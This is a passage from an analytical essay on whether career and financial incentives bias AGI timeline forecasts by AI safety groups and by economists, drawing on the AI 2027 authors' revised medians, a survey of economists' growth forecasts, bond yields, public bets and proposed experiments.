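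Near-term forecasts also invite public grading. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted AGI by 2027 in a widely read essay, *Situational Awareness*. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judged three of its major predictions on track, two open, two too early to grade, and one clearly wrong, the prediction that open-source models would fade. It also stated what evidence would reverse each verdict. Nobody can produce a comparable scorecard for a forecast that gives only a date of 2050 for AGI.

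### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

*AI 2027* was published in April 2025 and described AGI arriving in 2027. At the time, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The title names an earlier year than either median, which looks like shading the forecast to get attention.

The group gave another explanation in the first footnote on the scenario's front page. The story had AGI arriving in roughly the year the group thought most likely, and its members' medians were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median can easily differ. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, then 18% for 2027, 14% for 2028 and 10% for 2029, with no later year above 10%. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029, and there is an 82% chance that AGI doesn't arrive in 2027. A scenario that follows events all the way through needs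 dates, and Lifland said on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the group knew of no good scenarios of that kind.

*AI 2027* also kept its date for a more ordinary reason. According to a comment quoted in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing, and by then it was too late to set the whole story a year later. Attention did play some part in the title. Kokotajlo recalled that others had convinced him it should be short and include the number 27, and a defender of the choice doubted that the alternatives would have attracted as many readers. Kokotajlo later said that "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been better. The group disclosed its members' real medians but chose a title that most people would take for an earlier forecast.

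The group has since published its members' medians for AGI, which it defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

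The April 2026 row is approximate because the group said only that both medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half. The group moved its dates slightly earlier again in August 2026.

Kokotajlo's AGI forecast changed most before OpenAI was paying him. His median fell from about 2050 to about 2030 during 2020, judging from the probabilities he gave at the time. In 2022, the year he joined the company, it fell from 2029 to 2027. That later change could reflect inside information, the influence of colleagues or the public progress of AI. His median was still 2027 in January 2025, months after he had left.

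Kokotajlo then moved his forecasts to later dates during 2025, just as *AI 2027* was making him famous for predicting an early one. Newspapers made the change look worse than it was. The *Guardian* reported in a headline that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project complained that the *Guardian* and others had compared the scenario's most likely year with a median from the new model, which then used Lifland's assumptions by default, not Kokotajlo's. A forecaster who cared mainly about publicity or consistency would have had good reason to keep the old date.

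Lifland and Halstead have also published more cautious forecasts than their own models produced. In April 2025, Lifland's model gave December 2028 as the date for a superhuman coder, but Lifland forecast 2030 to allow for mistakes in the model. Halstead's August 2026 probabilities for an automated coder were about ten percentage points below the model's. If they were skewing their forecasts toward early dates, they could have just reported the models' output.

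Kokotajlo's date has also receded, which is less favourable to him. Between December 2022 and April 2026, his median stayed between about two and a half and five years away, using the group's convention that a forecast of 2027 means the middle of that year. An honest forecaster can produce this pattern, which critics have long mocked as AGI always being a few years off. If AGI has a 15% chance of arriving each year until it arrives, the median always stays about 4.3 years ahead.

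Each year without AGI should count somewhat against such a view. Suppose that in December 2022 someone thought a 15% yearly chance of AGI and a 3% yearly chance were equally likely to be right. By April 2026, with no AGI, her probability for the 15% view should have fallen from 50% to 39%. That is a small change, and she would learn much more by checking whether AI was improving as fast as the 15% view required.

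In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project concluded that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in its AI 2027 scenario. In August it put the figure at 70–90%. It judged that the scenario had been right about the automation of coding and roughly right that Chinese models would be about six months behind. But China hadn't merged its AI projects into one national effort, security at the leading companies was worse than the scenario assumed, and a survey measure of how much the public cared about AI had hardly changed.

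The improvement from 65% to 70–90% may be partly due to how the group graded its predictions. Between the two reviews, it dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and computing power, and it left out one about a Chinese company's computing budget for lack of data. These choices may have been reasonable, but the group was grading its own predictions, and the grades affect its forecast dates. The automated coder arrives in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%.

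Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident in August because three ways of forecasting the automated coder gave similar dates, but the same people had chosen the inputs to all three. The group admitted it might have been subconsciously biased toward confirming its existing views. It had tried not to look at the results while choosing the numbers, but Lifland had seen the output of a simple version of one model before setting his. In August the group also decided to assume that only technical limits slow AI down, which makes its forecasts harder to prove wrong. If governments intervene in 2027 and no automated coder appears, the group can say its condition wasn't met.

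### Kokotajlo's OpenAI shares

When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he risked losing shares he had already earned. *The New York Times* reported that June that the shares were worth about $1.7 million, most of his net worth, and that he had been prepared to give them all up. After the agreements became public, OpenAI said it would not take back former employees' shares, so he didn't have to give his up.

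His refusal to sign is good evidence that he was sincere. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 20% of people who really feared what AI companies were doing would refuse, and 1% of people who were only pretending would. A listener who started at even odds should then become 95% confident that a person who refused was sincere. That February he had written that he expected to need "the money" within three years, since he gave AGI a 50% chance by then. This weakens the objection that money means less to someone who expects the world to change completely within a few years.

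Kokotajlo's refusal is no evidence that his date was right, because people will give up as much for a sincere belief that is wrong as for one that is right. In 1844 some followers of the American preacher William Miller gave away their property before the October day on which they expected Christ to return. Moreover, Kokotajlo refused in order to stay free to criticise OpenAI. A colleague who expected AGI in 2045 and distrusted the company just as much could have made the same choice.

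The episode rules out the idea that he gave early dates to protect his OpenAI shares, but he still has other incentives, because he later founded an organisation best known for a scenario called "AI 2027".

### Comparing the two charges

| | Economists and professional forecasters, toward caution | AI companies and safety groups, toward early dates |
|---|---|---|
| Size of reward | Publications, tenure, a sound reputation | Investment and shares at companies; grants, jobs and attention at nonprofits |
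| Speed of feedback | Slow for long-range forecasts | Faster, because early dates fall due first |
| Evidence of shading | Reports that a few senior economists privately agree with bolder views | A title with an earlier year than its authors' medians, though a footnote explained it |
| Evidence of selection | Some departures to AI companies, too few to move the average much | Insiders' own accounts and a strong reason to expect it, but no good measurement |

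The biggest rewards are for forecasting AGI soon, but they are available to only a few people. Executives and large shareholders might gain billions. A junior researcher at a safety nonprofit has her salary and her relationships with colleagues at stake, much as an assistant professor of economics does, so it would be a mistake to treat her forecast like that of someone selling shares.

Feedback restrains forecasts of early AGI more than forecasts of late AGI. Anthropic has officially said that it expects AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses" by early 2027, so its forecast can be checked soon. People who expect rapid progress have also agreed to be tested sooner. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the AI Futures Project, reviews a survey that asked for forecasts only a year ahead. An economist whose median is 2050 can make checkable short-term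 predictions too, but the date alone exposes her to very little feedback, which leaves more room for her colleagues' opinions to influence it.

There is little evidence that either economists or AI company researchers shade their forecasts. The reports of private agreement among economists come from an advocate, and the AI company researchers who gave early dates in private were talking to people who publish forecasts. Nobody has measured how much the penalties for early and late dates differ in either group.

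The two sides differ most in selection. Students usually choose economics for reasons unrelated to AGI, whereas people often join a safety organisation because they already think AGI is close. Surveying that organisation's staff is therefore a poor way to find out whether AGI is close. In the example of the 1,000 graduates, 56% of those who joined expected AGI within ten years, and that figure would have been the same even if their forecast was wrong.

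## Tests that separate incentives from beliefs

An economist who makes her AI forecasts more conservative to protect her reputation should give bolder ones when her colleagues can't see them, or when being too cautious would cost her money. Surveys, bond prices and bets each change what a forecaster stands to lose, so all three can help show whether economists believe what they publish.

### What economists forecast in private

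The most detailed private forecasts so far come from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on the economic effects of AI, which Ezra Karger and others ran from October 2025 to February 2026. It covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy institutes), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Economists and AI experts earned $100 an hour for five to ten hours' work, and superforecasters earned $60 an hour. The researchers also offered $500 prizes for the best written reasoning but nothing for accuracy, so nobody could lose money by making a bold forecast that proved wrong.

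In the published results, the researchers labelled comments with the writer's group, such as "economist", and left out names. But they knew who had written what, since they emailed people whose answers looked inconsistent. Several of the researchers are also academic economists. Respondents who cared what the researchers thought, or who weren't sure they would stay unnamed, still had some reason to be careful, though much less than if they had been writing an article or giving an interview.

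Respondents divided their probability among three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030. Under slow progress, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. Under moderate progress, it can handle almost all freelance programming jobs that take a person up to five days. Under rapid progress, no freelance programmer can outperform it, and robots can do the dishes in any home in the world. AI can also write a prize-winning novel and manage a company as well as a highly competent chief executive. Economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance on average.

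Respondents then forecast annual growth in the United States. These are the medians for 2045 to 2049:

| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 | Growth forecast | Growth forecast given rapid progress | 80% range given rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 62% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
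| Public | 59% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

Economists expected about as much progress in AI as the AI experts did, but they were cautious about economic growth. Even if AI could outperform people at most mental and physical work by 2030, the median economist expected slower growth in the late 2040s than the 4.06% annual average from 1951 to 1973.

A penalty within economics for high growth forecasts might explain some of the gap between the economists' forecast of 3.5% and the AI experts' 5.3%. But the AI experts don't need to please economics journals, so such a penalty can't explain why they also stayed far below the 30% growth that some writers on transformative AI discuss.

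Some economists gave radical answers. One thought there was at least a 10% risk of catastrophe by 2050, and so entered −100% as the low end of the range for growth. The same economist's best case was 20% growth, described as "material utopia for all". So the survey was private enough for at least some economists to express views that a journal referee might have rejected. If most of the others had been hiding similar views, the medians should have been much higher.

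The forecasts also fit together. An economist who shaded only her headline forecast would report less growth than her other answers implied. Treating the group's figures as one person's, and using the medians of 2.0% for slow progress and 2.8% for moderate progress, the implied forecast for the late 2040s is:

0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.8% + 0.14 × 3.5% = 2.6%

This is almost exactly the 2.5% that economists reported. The check is weak because someone who shaded every answer would pass it, and the researchers had invited people to correct inconsistent answers. They also queried growth forecasts above 30% and answers in which AI's effect ran opposite to the direction that more than 85% of participants expected. Such queries could push dissenters toward the majority, but they seem to have had little effect. After the corrections and exclusions, economists' median forecast for growth under rapid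 progress fell from 3.5% to 3.3% for the late 2020s and stayed at 3.5% for the late 2040s.

### Comparing them with official forecasts

If public forecasts are shaded down, economists should also forecast more growth in private than institutions do in public, and they did. Their median forecast for 2025 to 2029 was 2.5%, while eight of the nine published forecasts that the researchers collected were between 1.9% and 2.1%. For the late 2040s, the economists forecast 2.5%, while the two available published forecasts were 1.3% and 1.6%.

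The superforecasters and the public had no professional reputation in economics to protect, but they gave similar numbers to the economists. A simpler explanation is that everyone saw a graph of past growth, which had averaged 2.4% over the previous five years, and stayed close to it. The researchers suggest that respondents may have relied too heavily on the historical data. One of the eight lower forecasts came from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which also doesn't tell the public who made which forecast.

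### Whether senior economists are bolder

If career fears make economists' forecasts conservative, those with the most secure jobs should make the boldest forecasts. The survey provides only indirect evidence on this. Its respondents were younger and more often European than the economists invited, so the researchers gave extra weight to experienced and North American respondents. This lowered the median forecast for growth in the late 2040s under rapid AI progress from 4.0% to 3.5%.

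Experienced economists may therefore be more cautious about growth, the opposite of what the career explanation predicts, although the difference could also be between Americans and Europeans. The same reweighting made forecasts about work more radical. Economists' median forecast for the share of adults working or looking for work in 2050, if AI progresses rapidly, fell from 58% to 55%. The actual share was about 62% at the time of the survey.

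Another group of economists, on the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, answered some of the same questions in February 2026. Most of the economists who originally joined that panel were professors. The panel economists gave rapid progress a median chance of 20%, compared with 10% in the main survey, and their median growth forecast for the late 2040s under rapid progress was 4.0%. They might have been bolder because they were more eminent, had followed AI more closely, or answered later than most of the main survey's respondents.

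Success in the leading journals would more directly measure how much the profession has rewarded an economist. About 37% of the economists in the main survey, or roughly 25 people, had published in one of the five leading journals. With so few people, a comparison with the other economists could reliably detect only a large difference, of around seven percentage points, in the average chance each group gave to rapid progress.

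### What economists disagree about

Tom Cunningham had argued that people disagree about future growth mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. To test this, Karger and his colleagues analysed the variance of the growth forecasts, which measures how widely they are spread. Suppose someone picks an AI scenario at random, using the economists' probabilities, then picks an economist, and then draws a growth rate from that economist's range for the scenario. Repeated many times, this gives a wide spread of growth rates. For the late 2020s, the Forecasting Research Institute attributes the spread to these sources:

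| Source of the spread | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

By this measure, disagreement about AI's effect on growth was roughly 50 times as important as disagreement about AI progress. But economists still disagreed a good deal about AI progress. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more.

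The economists' disagreement about AI mattered so little because they thought rapid progress would add little to growth. The shares in the table imply that they expected it to add about one percentage point. If so, an economist who gives rapid progress a 20% chance should expect only 0.13 points more growth than one who gives it a 7% chance. If rapid progress added ten points, the difference would be 1.3 points. In the researchers' own made-up example, rapid progress adds about four to six points, and disagreement about the scenario accounts for 11% of the variance, while disagreement about growth within a scenario accounts for only 3%.

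The scenarios also stop in 2030, so two people who choose the same one may imagine very different AI in 2045. Bayesian Investor, the dissenting superforecaster, expected AI and robots to replace most human labour during the 2030s under either moderate or rapid progress. One economist expected all three scenarios to reach the rapid level by 2050. Some of the apparent disagreement about economics in forecasts for the late 2040s is therefore probably disagreement about AI.

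The analysis still shows that any shading would have to be in the growth forecasts, since economists predicted impressive AI but not impressive growth. Their colleagues might punish a wild forecast about growth more than one about software, because economists judge one another on growth. But growth is also the subject on which their training most influences their views, so a sincere economist who had learned how slowly electricity spread through factories would give the same answers.

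### Who took the survey

The researchers contacted 4,866 economists and AI experts, and 147 (3%) finished the survey. They later excluded 26 who didn't meet their criteria. Among superforecasters, 38 of 54 finished.

With so few responses, a modest difference in willingness to take part could seriously distort the results. Suppose 200 of 2,000 invited economists hold radical views. If 8% of them answer and 4% of the others do, radicals make up 18% of the sample instead of 10%. If only 2% of the radicals answer, they make up 5%. The researchers' weights corrected for experience and location, which wouldn't remove this bias. Economists who find AI talk embarrassing or boring may have ignored the invitation.

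Bayesian Investor also worried that the AI experts who took part were unrepresentative. About 2,200 invitations went to people at AI companies, and only 30 people from those companies took part. He suggested that these were perhaps the people who had seen the least effect from AI and so had hours to spare. He had expected AI experts to forecast five or ten times as much growth for 2050 as they did. If he is right about who answered, the true gap between economists and AI company employees is wider than it appears in the survey.

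In the February survey, he himself forecast growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050, which would make the economy about 260 times as large. Growth of 2.5% a year would make it 1.6 times as large. He reasoned that AI able to do human work is like a rapidly growing population, so growth would be limited mainly by how fast factories could build robots. He also thought that the usual lags in adopting new technology would matter much less once AI could start and run companies. He suspected that many of the survey's forecasts were too low by a factor of about ten, and he was puzzled that so few participants seemed to have considered his model.

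Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, paid for the survey. It is a major funder of work on the dangers of AI, so any influence it had on the results would probably have made the forecasts bolder, not more cautious.

The survey is moderately good evidence against shading. Economists remained cautious when their reputations were mostly safe, and so did superforecasters and AI experts. The survey isn't evidence against selection, or against the possibility that economists learned caution in their training.

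### What bond prices imply

An investor who is too cautious about AI loses money, whatever his colleagues think. If economists and bank forecasters expect a boom they won't predict in public, some of them should be trading on it, or advising people who do. Market prices should then imply faster growth than published forecasts do.

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed looking for this in real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. (Halperin was also one of the researchers behind the survey.) In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, they argue that people who expect to be much richer in 2040 have less reason to save today, as do people who expect AI to have killed them by then. In either case fewer people want to lend, and borrowers have to pay more. In a standard model, the real interest rate is:

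r = ρ + γg + δ

Here ρ is people's impatience, g is expected growth, γ is how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, growth of 2% with no risk of extinction gives a real rate of 3%. Growth of 10% with no risk of extinction gives 11%, and so does growth of 2% with an 8% yearly chance of extinction. A high real rate therefore wouldn't show whether investors expected rapid growth or extinction, but a low one suggests they expect neither.

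Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that higher expected growth was associated with higher long-term real interest rates across countries and over time. In early 2023, the US government could borrow for 30 years at less than 2% above inflation. They concluded that investors weren't expecting transformative AI during those 30 years.

This method detects confident expectations of a boom much better than it detects a serious possibility of one. Suppose investors see a 20% chance that growth will be 10% a year for the next 30 years, and an 80% chance that it will be 2%. Their average growth forecast is 3.6%, up from 2% without the possible boom. But in the same model, the 30-year real rate rises by only about 0.7 percentage points, because a fixed payment in 30 years is worth most if people are still relatively poor then, so the slow-growth case dominates the bond's price. At even odds of a boom,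 the rate would rise by about two points. Government borrowing or central bank policy can easily move real rates by 0.7 points, so low rates in 2023 were evidence that investors weren't nearly certain of a boom, but only weak evidence against their seeing a one-in-five chance of one.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied how American bond yields changed around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024, rather than comparing overall levels. On average, long-term yields fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. In their model, this means investors had come to expect slower consumption growth or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, had become less likely.

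However, prices respond to surprises, so releasing a model that was less capable than investors expected could lower yields even if they still thought AGI was near. There were also few major releases in those two years, and other economic news came out in the same weeks.

If an AI boom raised the 30-year real rate from 2% to 4%, a bond whose only payment came after 30 years would lose about 44% of its value, and investors who had bet against it could make a lot of money. But most large investors manage other people's money, and a fund manager who made this bet in 2026 and had to wait until 2033 for it to pay off might lose her clients first. Like a forecaster, she is safer being wrong along with everyone else, so a test based on market prices doesn't completely remove the effect of reputation.

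High share prices for AI companies aren't conclusive either, because those companies could earn enormous profits by taking business from other firms without making the whole economy grow much faster. There is no sign in bond prices that investors are trading on a boom that economists are afraid to predict. But many investors learned economics from the same textbooks, so they may share the economists' habits of thought.

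### Public bets

An economist who publicly sounds more sceptical about AI than she is should turn down bets that her public forecast makes attractive. Suppose she says that AI has a 5% chance of passing some test by 2030, and someone offers a bet in which she receives $200 if it fails and pays $800 if it passes. She expects to gain $150 if she believes her own forecast, but to lose $50 if she privately thinks the chance is 25%.

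Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University with a long record of winning public bets, has accepted several wagers about AI. In January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on one of his midterm exams, he bet Matthew Barnett that no AI would earn A grades on five of six such exams by January 2029. Two months later, GPT-4 got an A on the same exam. Caplan had badly underestimated AI, but he presumably believed his forecast, since he had staked money and his reputation on it. However, he is only one economist, and he is unusually willing to bet.

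In 2017 Caplan also bet Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI would not destroy the world before 2030. He paid Yudkowsky $100 in advance, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if Caplan wins. The bet works like a loan to Yudkowsky at about 5.5% a year above inflation, except that he never has to repay it if he is right. Caplan paid first because nobody could collect on the bet after extinction. But he has to trust Yudkowsky to pay 13 years later, and that trust is hard to establish between strangers or for large sums.

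Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, made a more detailed bet in late 2024 on whether AI could do at least eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel. The loser gives money to charity. These tasks are closer to what people mean by AGI than exam grades are, but the bettors need judges to decide whether a book is good enough.

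Growth is easier to measure, and two people could bet on whether official statistics will show growth above 10% in any year before 2040. However, the person who expects a boom has little use for the winnings. If she is ten times as rich by then, a dollar may be worth only a tenth as much to her. In that case, even if she gives a boom a 50% chance, she should want to win at least $10 for every dollar she risks. An economist betting against her might also find the $10 easier to spare in a boom, but unless he takes that into account, he will find those odds absurd. And if he expects AI to put him out of work, he may not want to owe money just then.

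Turning down a bet is therefore weak evidence of shading. People also refuse because they dislike gambling, don't trust the other person to pay, or can't agree on the wording. Accepting a bet is better evidence of sincerity, but it doesn't rule out slight shading, since the economist in the example would still expect to profit if her private estimate were 15%. Public bets also risk embarrassment, so a private bet for a large sum would be a better test than a well-publicized one for $100.

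### Two experiments still to run

Researchers could test for shading directly by randomly choosing which forecasters to name. They would first recruit economists who agreed to take part whether or not they were named, then tell half of them that their forecasts would appear under their names and promise the other half anonymity. If economists knew their group before agreeing, the most nervous would drop out of the named group, making that group's forecasts look bolder than they should. Economists who refused to risk being named would still be missing, so the experiment would probably understate any shading.

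Such an experiment would need about 170 economists in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point effect of naming. This assumes that their estimates of the chance of rapid progress vary as much as in the survey by Karger and others, where the standard deviation among economists was roughly ten percentage points. With a 3% response rate, researchers would need to send more than 11,000 invitations.

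A design that needs fewer people would first ask everyone for an anonymous forecast. The researchers would then invite everyone to update it, after telling a random half that their updated forecast would be published under their name. Comparing each person's two answers removes most of the variation between people. If the changes had a standard deviation of five points, 44 economists in each group would be enough, and the total of 88 is about as many as completed the 2026 survey. However, people who remember their first answer may stick to it to be consistent.

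Tenure offers a natural version of the same test, because an assistant professor who has been hiding radical views should feel freer to express them once her job is secure. Researchers would survey the same economists every year and compare those who had just received tenure with others of similar age who were still waiting. The comparison group is essential because everyone's forecasts may be changing as AI improves. If the newly tenured raised their average estimate of the chance of rapid progress from 10% to 22% while the others went from 10% to 20%, only two of the 12 percentage points could be due to tenure.

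| Test | If economists shade toward caution | If economists report what they believe |
|---|---|---|
| Naming forecasters at random | Named economists give lower chances of rapid progress and lower growth forecasts, especially if they lack tenure | Named and anonymous forecasts are about the same |
| Following economists through tenure | Forecasts become bolder soon after tenure, compared with those of colleagues still waiting | Both groups' forecasts change at about the same rate |

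The naming experiment should include AI company employees too. If they exaggerate in public to please employers or investors, named employees should give earlier dates than anonymous ones. A difference in both professions would support both accusations, and the sizes of the differences would show which group changes its forecasts more when named.

Naming economists could also make them think harder, because they don't want to look foolish. To separate this effect from shading, researchers should include questions that will resolve within a year, such as scores on new AI benchmarks. If the named economists were more cautious than the unnamed ones, greater accuracy would suggest that they had thought more carefully, while lower accuracy would suggest shading.

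Neither experiment would detect selection. To detect it, researchers would have to ask students for their AI forecasts when they start a doctorate and keep surveying them wherever they end up working.
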